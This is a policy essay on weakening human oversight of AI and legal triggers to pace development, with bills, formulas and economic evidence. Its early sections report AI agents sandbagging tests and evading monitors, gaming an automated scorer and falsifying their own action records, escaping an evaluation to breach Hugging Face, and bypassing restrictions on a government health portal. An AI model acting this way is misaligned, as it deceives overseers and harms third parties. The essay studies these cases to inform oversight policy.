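A capable reviewer with plenty of time still needs accurate information. One of the best sources has been the model's written chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that this source had become less reliable. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

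The system card for OpenAI's Astra model describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the model's score for control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. This means the model can more easily shape the text a supervisor reads, although in most contexts a developer would welcome a model that followed instructions more precisely.

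OpenAI notes that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This may reflect better behaviour, but a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also attract fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

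Competition could make the problem worse. OpenAI used a looped transformer, which lets a model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies were likely to take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that others might not stop there even if OpenAI did.

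Tests are the other main source of information, and they are less useful if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July, during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had identified the evaluation, read the published paper about it and formed a view of how its automated scorer would judge them. They then looked for ways to make illegitimate solutions look legitimate. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified small parts of the record of its own actions.

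This shows that a test result can reflect a model's assumptions about the test as much as its ordinary behaviour. The agents behaved badly because they were trying to pass the test and expected a check that the scorer did not make. Since this happened inside a test, it does not show that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The investigators could tell what had happened because the agents described their deceptions openly in their reasoning. If later models write less of this down, the next investigation will be harder.

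### Harm before anyone can act

To prevent a harm, people have to notice a problem, understand it and stop it before the damage is done:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Two incidents in 2026 show how far a leading developer could be from this. The dates for the first come from OpenAI's technical report, except the date of the police report, which comes from MyJoyOnline. The dates for the second come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's account and the Guardian's reporting.

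| Incident | Date of the act | Developer noticed | Authorities told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents got out on 8 July and breached Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face reported it to police and went public on 16 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the agency told the signals directorate on 15 September |

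In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the attack before the developer, OpenAI, did. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew about and let the evaluations resume on 7 July, but a day later agents had found another way out.

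OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. So different people at the company had noticed different parts of the problem, and nobody had put them together. Better software and ordinary management would both help with that.

Some evidence suggests that automated oversight could have worked here. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later ran its production review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in that result and ran the check with hindsight, but the result suggests that some of the failure came from leaving a working tool unused. Most of the delay was in noticing the problem, since responders began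 stopping evaluations on 19 July, the same day the alert came in.

Understanding everything that had happened took much longer. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 580 hours to read the messages and files, plus more time for the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were much longer. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

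The Medicare breach went unreported for 84 days. An OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending got past restrictions on a government statistics portal and reached files that were not public. OpenAI found this in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack, but waited to report it until it could give a detailed account. It then emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI has since acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

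OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian government's inquiry will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. But if the files had been more sensitive, nearly three months would have been plenty of time for someone to misuse them.

Outsiders can also learn about an incident late because the developer does not tell them. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That is a fair point about the industry, but OpenAI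 could have told the wiki's owners without a standard.

### How much AI research people still supervise closely

The incidents above began in training and testing, where developers also increasingly use AI to build more AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is partly one AI system's assessment of another.

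Judging by OpenAI's figures, people were still closely involved in its agents' work. Help Net Security reported that month that a human had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Neither figure measures oversight directly. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows how quickly the demand for supervision can grow, but it gives little evidence of its quality. A researcher may intervene when an agent is visibly stuck and still miss a subtle error in the work of an agent that finishes smoothly. A task that needed no intervention may have had a careful reviewer at the end or none at all. To show whether supervision works, the companies would need to report how often their staff catch errors that are known to be there.

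### What Article 14 of the AI Act takes for granted

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that fit each system's risks, autonomy and context.

Under the article, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers should remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match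 before anyone acts on it.

On a strict reading, Article 14 makes effective oversight a condition of selling a system it covers, so a provider would break the law by selling one that nobody could supervise. A regulator who enforced the word "effectively" could keep such a system off the market.

In practice, Article 14 relies heavily on the assumption that Green criticises. It lists abilities that overseers should have, but sets no success rate that they must reach. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still leave the overseer unable to recognise a wrong answer. The participants in *Confirmation bias* knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but their own research still made them more confident in its mistakes. A second reviewer helps if the first one was careless, but much less if neither can judge the work. Technical standards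 could address this by requiring tests with real overseers and planted errors, which would bring Article 14 close to what Green proposed.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 14 covers people who supervise a high-risk product in use, so it would do little about an agent that escapes from a developer's internal evaluation, the kind of failure that most alarmed governments in 2026.

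### Choosing the point of failure

This evidence shows oversight weakening rather than stopping at a particular moment. Human review at He's company fell by 21 percentage points but did not disappear. In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in ability grew, and success rates varied widely between tasks. A company might therefore supervise its customer-service software well and its automated research badly.

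The measures do not change together. Human review became rarer at He's company while the share of reversed changes stayed flat. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor while its behaviour was better in OpenAI's tests. Whether oversight got worse in either case depends on whether one measures what people can check or what goes wrong. A measure of what goes wrong may show no problem until a rare disaster happens.

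The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes and on how often a system gets the chance to do harm. Suppose that supervisors catch each dangerous act with probability $d$, and that there are $n$ such acts. If each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - d^{\,n}.$$

With $d$ at 99%, the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over a hundred. The attempts would be less independent if agents shared what they learned, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, because one agent that found a gap could show it to the rest. Accepting a 1% miss rate would be reckless for attempts to sabotage the training of the next model, though it might be fine for spelling mistakes on a website.

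People have to choose the point at which oversight counts as ineffective by deciding which tasks matter, how many misses they will accept and what evidence a developer must produce. Engineers can estimate the miss rate, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Legislators who want a limit that takes effect when oversight fails have to define that point in the statute or leave the decision to whoever enforces the limit.

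## Limits that take hold when human oversight fails

Lawmakers who want a legal limit to take effect when human oversight fails must decide what to measure, what result triggers the limit, how much margin to leave for delay, what the developer must then do or stop doing, and what allows the work to resume.

Suppose that every three months an outside evaluator plants 200 flaws in the work of a company's AI research agents and counts how many the human supervisors catch. If they catch fewer than 98%, the company has to stop using agents to build new models. It may start again once supervisors have caught at least 99% twice in a row. Without a condition for restarting, a temporary limit could turn into a permanent ban, or the company could get it lifted by lobbying.

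This example measures oversight directly. Most proposals from 2026 instead use capability or computing power, which are easier to measure, on the assumption that oversight will fail above some level.

### How early the trigger has to come

Say that oversight fails when models reach capability $C$, and that capability doubles every $T$ months. Let $m$ be the gap between measurements and $d$ the time from the alarm until the limit takes effect. At worst, a model passes the trigger just after a measurement, so nobody notices for $m$ months, and developers carry on for another $d$ months. Capability grows by a factor of $2^{(m+d)/T}$ in that time. To keep it from passing $C$, lawmakers have to put the trigger at

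$$C \times 2^{-(m+d)/T}.$$

Here is the trigger as a percentage of $C$, for the same doubling times of the time horizon as before:

| Total delay $m+d$ | $T$ = 7 months | $T$ = 4 months | $T$ = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4% | 1% |

A long delay makes a limit hard to defend. With a four-month doubling time and an 18-month delay, lawmakers would have to stop developers at 4% of the dangerous level, when the models may look harmless. Existing models may already be past that point, in which case the rule would ban current work. Cutting the delay to six months would let lawmakers set the limit eight times higher.

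In September 2026 Amodei worried that within roughly 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a limit with a total delay of 18 months should have triggered 6 to 12 months before he wrote.

The formula assumes steady growth and perfect measurement. If a new model can turn out $J$ times as capable as the trend predicts, and tests can understate its ability by a factor of $E$, the trigger has to drop to

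$$\frac{C}{J \times E} \times 2^{-(m+d)/T}.$$

If $J$ is 2 and $E$ is 1.5, a three-month delay requires a trigger at 20% of $C$ instead of 59%. Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. In the example with planted flaws, the difference between 98% and 99% is only two missed flaws out of 200, so bad luck alone could shut down a company's research.

Recursive self-improvement would be a bigger problem because it would shorten $T$. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that progress might then become 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as fast. At five times the speed, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about 24 days, and the trigger for a three-month delay would fall from 59% of $C$ to 7%. Regulators who had relied on the old growth rate would act far too late. This is a good reason to directly restrict the use of AI to build AI, without waiting for models to reach some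 level of capability.

### The proposals of late 2026

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. California's government had also published recommendations, and Amodei had outlined the federal law he wanted.

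| Proposal | Measurement | Trigger | Delay | Duty | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment | Unacceptable danger, or growth beyond required bounds | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Stay within bounds on capability growth or inputs, maintain human oversight, hold back blocked models | Meeting government safety standards |
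| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations assess models | Any planned release of an advanced model | None for releases, since approval comes first | Hold the release | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' risk and incident reports, plus independent verification | A model that the government judges dangerous | The time it takes to report and assess the danger | Report risks and incidents, hold back blocked models | No binding federal safety standard |
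| California's recommendations | Quarterly reports on computing power, plus licensed evaluators | A risk that the state judges unacceptable, or an imminent danger | Up to three months between compute reports, two days for most incident reports | Cap the compute for AI-run research, or shut a model down | Proof of compliance, if a court requires it |
| Amodei's waiting period | Comparison of a new model with earlier ones | A much more capable model | None, since the wait starts after training | Keep the model out of work on its successors, except for safety research | The end of 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |

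Of the three federal bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

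That second power comes closest to an oversight trigger, but there would be no trigger until CAISI set the levels. Congress would be letting CAISI decide when oversight counts as ineffective. Officials who know the technology may well judge this better than legislators, though they will face heavy pressure from the companies.

The 18-month wait is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders in the meantime, but the sponsors describe that power narrowly. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and by that point most of the time to prevent harm has passed.

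Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The company would have to wait for an answer, so a slow decision would not allow a model to be released without review. But a release licence would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. SAFE would cover more of the risk because evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally.

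The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July version contained something close to an oversight trigger. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, it listed four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which required no harm. These three were unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, except in a test designed to provoke that. Developers would have to report these incidents, but the same post criticises the bill for still letting the government act only on large events.

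Triggers like these go off after oversight has failed, so they leave no margin for error. They can still work if small failures come before large ones and officials act on the small ones. Fines may not be enough to make developers take the triggers seriously, and an order to stop using a model would matter far more. The July version allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A year of fines for one violation would come to at most $365 million, less than 0.04% of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

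### California's cap and Amodei's wait

California's November 2026 recommendations address AI-run research by regulating computing power. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. It could also order an emergency shutdown if danger was imminent and the company wasn't already acting. Companies would have to report any loss of control to the authorities, even if nobody was hurt.

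Quarterly reporting alone brings $m$ to three months, before anyone starts drafting an order. If agreeing on a cap and imposing it took another three months, the trigger would have to be set at 35% of $C$. More frequent reports would be an easy improvement, because companies presumably track their computing power much more often than once a quarter.

Passing the law is the bigger delay. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028, but he thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as the summer of 2027. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. It is also unclear whether the cap will survive. The incoming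 governor, Xavier Becerra, named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers when he welcomed the report, but he left out the cap.

Amodei's proposal would give people 60 to 90 days to study a much more capable model before it helped to build the next one, whether or not anyone had spotted a danger. He compares this waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

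The wait is one of five principles in Amodei's November essay, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block unacceptable ones, including their training and internal use. Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on computing power, but doesn't specify the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency such as CAISI.

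### How developers could get round a limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides ways to pace AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and would combine all three in sequence. Input limits restrict the resources used in development, safety gates require developers to meet a standard before going further, and speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four more specific options on the AI Futures Project's blog.

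Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. They see the pause as a stopgap until rules are in place that let training resume.

Their second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so they would instead check that the company published all code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. This is clever because a company that used the safety share for valuable capability research would have to give the results to its competitors.

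Leicht likes that input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they seem fairly easy to game. A company could sell cheap access to a partner that used the model to produce training data, and count this as customer use. It could also develop better algorithms, and if these doubled its efficiency, 5% of its compute would do as much as 10% did before. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capabilities as well and adjust the shares. California's cap has the same weakness, and Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade it by relabeling their work.

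The third option is a speed limit on AI-run research. Companies could use a model for this research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow progress and delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve themselves.

The margin formula gives a rough comparison between this and Amodei's wait. If capability doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model is about 21% as capable as the newest one. The figure is 60% after 90 days, 71% after 60 days, and 92% after the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. By this measure, a 14-day wait hardly weakens the models that do the research, although two weeks of study may still reveal something important.

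A company could get around a speed limit by releasing a series of slightly better models, none of them "much more capable" than the one before. It could also declare training finished early, to start the clock, and keep improving the model afterwards. Or it could train an old model on the outputs of a new one and let the old model do the research, so a law would have to treat the retrained model as new. The exemption for safety work in Amodei's proposal also needs a check, and the publication rule from the second option might provide one.

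The fourth option is a safety gate, which Lifland and colleagues consider the best option if the government does it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. A company could then choose a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient to lower its assessed risk. The example figure is alarmingly high, though, because a 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% over a year.

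Safety gates can be gamed because they rest on judgment. Developers can train models to pass particular tests, and models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Developers can also look for a lenient assessor. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that an October draft bill from Anthropic would have let evaluators certify themselves. According to the article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, objected that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing assessors helps, and having the government choose and pay them would help too.

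Each of these limits is fairly easy to evade on its own, which is a good argument for combining them. A company that relabelled its research compute would still have to explain why its models were improving faster than the speed limit allowed. Leicht also expects politicians to act whether or not anyone has prepared a good method, and to choose a blunt measure, such as shutting down one or two labs.

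### If nobody knows in advance

Xue Lan, who heads an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, doubts that companies will know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. He expressed this doubt at a forum in Hong Kong, according to the Free Press Journal.

A strong objection to capability thresholds is that a company starting a training run may not know whether the result will be well below the dangerous level or well above it. A larger safety margin gives some protection, but it would also stop many models that would have been safe.

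But a law does not always need a forecast, because regulators can require tests of the trained model before the company deploys it. Containment during those tests is therefore very important. Amodei's waiting period depends even less on prediction, because someone only has to judge whether a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, not whether it is dangerous.

Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and spoke at the same forum, would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This would spare most AI development, but Xue's objection still applies, because someone has to know beforehand what a system could do.

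Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further than Xue. According to Common Dreams (2026), they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Judging models case by case, they say, would therefore produce "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

The damage done by poor safety tests depends on who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear. If developers may go ahead unless someone proves a model is dangerous, poor tests will let dangerous models through. If developers must instead show that a model is safe, poor tests will mostly delay their own work, which gives them a strong reason to improve the tests. California's recommendations lean towards this second approach on compliance. Companies would have to prove that they follow the rules, and a court could make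 that proof a condition of further development. But a company can comply with every rule and still build something dangerous, so the standards themselves would have to require evidence of safety.

According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how much AI systems develop later models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is done without human review. These figures would measure failing oversight much more directly than a general capability score does, but a bill like this would provide only the measurement, so it would need to be paired with a limit.

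### If the regulator fails

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

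The worry about officials is reasonable, as the unexplained order against Anthropic's models in June showed. A regulator can block a safe model or let a dangerous one through, and protections against one mistake often make the other more likely.

To keep officials from stalling, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind, which seems quite likely if several companies submit models at once.

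Under Anthropic's October draft, as Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, points out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

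Making the regulator go to court first protects well against a capricious official, but it adds to $d$. With a four-month doubling time, six months of litigation would mean setting the trigger almost two-thirds lower. It would be better to let the regulator issue a short order immediately, have a court review it within days, and let it lapse unless the regulator produced evidence. The regulator could then act quickly enough to matter, but would find it hard to abuse the order for long.

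Amodei's November proposals also include several safeguards against a federal regulator that is too lenient. Licensed third parties could test models alongside government agencies, states could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for damage. SAFE's sponsors likewise say their bill sets a minimum standard that states could exceed. These measures would do little about an overbearing regulator, since each additional authority could also block a model.

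Le Pogam's complaint about large companies is partly right. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a startup like Argil would not have to pay for evaluators. It would face the full cost only if it became a frontier developer, and by then it could probably afford it. But this exemption would not stop the existing leaders from shaping the rules in their own favour, and Anthropic's October draft suggests that they will try.

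### If slowing down is not enough

Casar and Sanders, who want to ban superintelligence, think a speed limit is far too weak, and several researchers agree. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car driving through thick fog at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h would not avert the danger, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85.

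Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude from the start of recursive self-improvement to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Six of the legal waits Amodei wants would add at most 12 to 18 months, and probably less, because older models could continue doing research during each wait. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Even on generous assumptions, his waiting period would provide only the lower part of that range.

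Amodei rejects a halt mainly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. Leicht adds that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. Häggström's car analogy also involves only the car's own passengers, whereas a country that stops developing AI may still face whatever another country builds.

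A ban on superintelligence also needs most of the same machinery as a speed limit. Somebody has to decide when a system in development is about to exceed human intelligence, early enough to stop the work, so Xue's objection applies here too. A complete halt to frontier training would avoid that problem, since inspectors would only need to check whether large training runs were under way. That simplicity is the best practical argument for a halt, and it is why Lifland and colleagues would begin with a pause if dangerous capabilities were close.

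The two camps disagree less than they seem to if regulators can block further training whenever safety falls behind, as Amodei proposes. Depending on how strict the thresholds are, his plan could stop development for years or hardly restrict anyone. He has not suggested any values, so his critics have no reason to assume the thresholds would be strict. They are right that the waiting period alone is too short.

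### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers have tried triggers of this kind voluntarily. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy had a measurement, a trigger, a duty to stop and a condition for continuing, but no outside authority could enforce it.

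Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy centers on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, which give outsiders more information about the risks but do not commit the company to stop.

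The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone loses money and influence, and the dangerous systems may arrive at nearly the same time anyway. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company will rarely have the significant lead required for a pause. Anthropic also removed the firm commitment just before the summer's incidents, which would have tested it most.

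Anthropic has still slowed down voluntarily since then. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. The delay and the staff moves count against the cynical view that companies never give anything up for safety.

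But no trigger caused the delay, which Amodei said was not a response to any incident. He said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic decides when to slow down, for how long and what counts as enough progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic's restraint evidently did not make it wait.

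Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He says that passing as much of his five-part programme as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock does not believe him, because Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which lacked most of what the November essay proposes. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Bullock wants someone to write the strong bill that Amodei describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

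## Whether regulation slows, redirects or stops development

A strong federal bill of the kind Bullock wants would have drawbacks. Its opponents often say it would stop progress, which can mean several things.

Suppose that capability doubles every $T$ months. A rule might hold up every model by $D$ months without changing the pace, so that capability after $t$ months is

$$A_0 \times 2^{(t-D)/T}.$$

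This lowers the level of progress, but developers never fall more than $D$ months behind where they would have been. A rule that lengthened $T$ would lower the rate instead, and the shortfall would grow every year. Or a rule might change the direction of progress, so that developers did as much research as before but on different things. Here is capability as a share of what it would have been without the rule, if it would otherwise have doubled every four months:

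| Effect of the rule | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| A single delay of 6 months | 35% | 35% |
| Doubling every 5 months instead of every 4 | 66% | 29% |

The delay looks much worse at first, but within three years the slightly slower pace has held capability back more. Saying that regulation would stop progress is a far stronger claim than saying it would cause either of these, because capability would no longer double at all.

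### Apps after the GDPR

Some of the most striking figures on regulation and innovation come from European privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and about 600,000 left in the quarter when it did. Over the year around that date, 1.4 million apps left, roughly 1.1 million more than usual, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

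Some of the apps that never appeared would have been useful. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually cut consumer surplus (what users gain beyond what they pay) by 32%. They do not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

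They also surveyed 650 German developers, whose answers help explain how the law had this effect. The problems they reported included administrative burdens (85%), extra costs (48%) and not knowing the regulation's details (36%). One in seven had withdrawn an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had removed several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Clearer rules could have prevented those removals without weakening privacy.

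The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The GDPR applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data, so it may have driven out apps everywhere, but something else could have affected the whole market. In 2017, for example, Google removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its policies.

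Janßen and colleagues found that app exits peaked just as the law took effect, and that apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). The law therefore probably caused much of the exit, though the exact share is uncertain.

An app may earn so little that a modest legal bill makes it unprofitable, which is not true of a frontier model. In AI, the closest equivalents to app makers are the many small companies that build products on other companies' models. If complying with an AI law cost $20 million a year regardless of a company's size, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture". The accusation has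 some support, because fixed costs like these favour large firms.

The GDPR figures are more reassuring about companies moving abroad. A developer in Taiwan gained little by being outside the EU, because the law applies based on where users live. An AI law would work the same way if it covered every model sold in a country, but if it covered only training inside the country, developers would have a reason to train elsewhere.

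### French firms just below 50 employees

Many AI proposals exempt small developers, which avoids much of this problem but creates another. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how the prospect of regulation affects firms that are still exempt.

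The researchers found a sharp drop in the share of innovative firms just below 50 employees. That could have had other causes, so they also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their existing export markets. Firms usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold, which seemed reluctant to grow to a size where the regulations would apply.

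The researchers then fitted a model of the whole economy. In it, the regulation acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated the drop in innovation at 5.4% and attributed four-fifths of it to each firm innovating less.

This effect slows progress only slightly. If an AI law slowed progress by the same 5.7%, a four-month doubling time would become about 4.2 months, and capability would grow 7.1-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. French labour law isn't a good guide to the size of any AI law's effect, but it shows that regulation can slow progress without coming close to stopping it.

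The regulation also shifted innovation towards saving labour. It reduced only incremental patents, perhaps because a firm that was going to cross the threshold wanted a gain big enough to justify it. By contrast, a study of multinational companies found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation, as Aghion and colleagues note.

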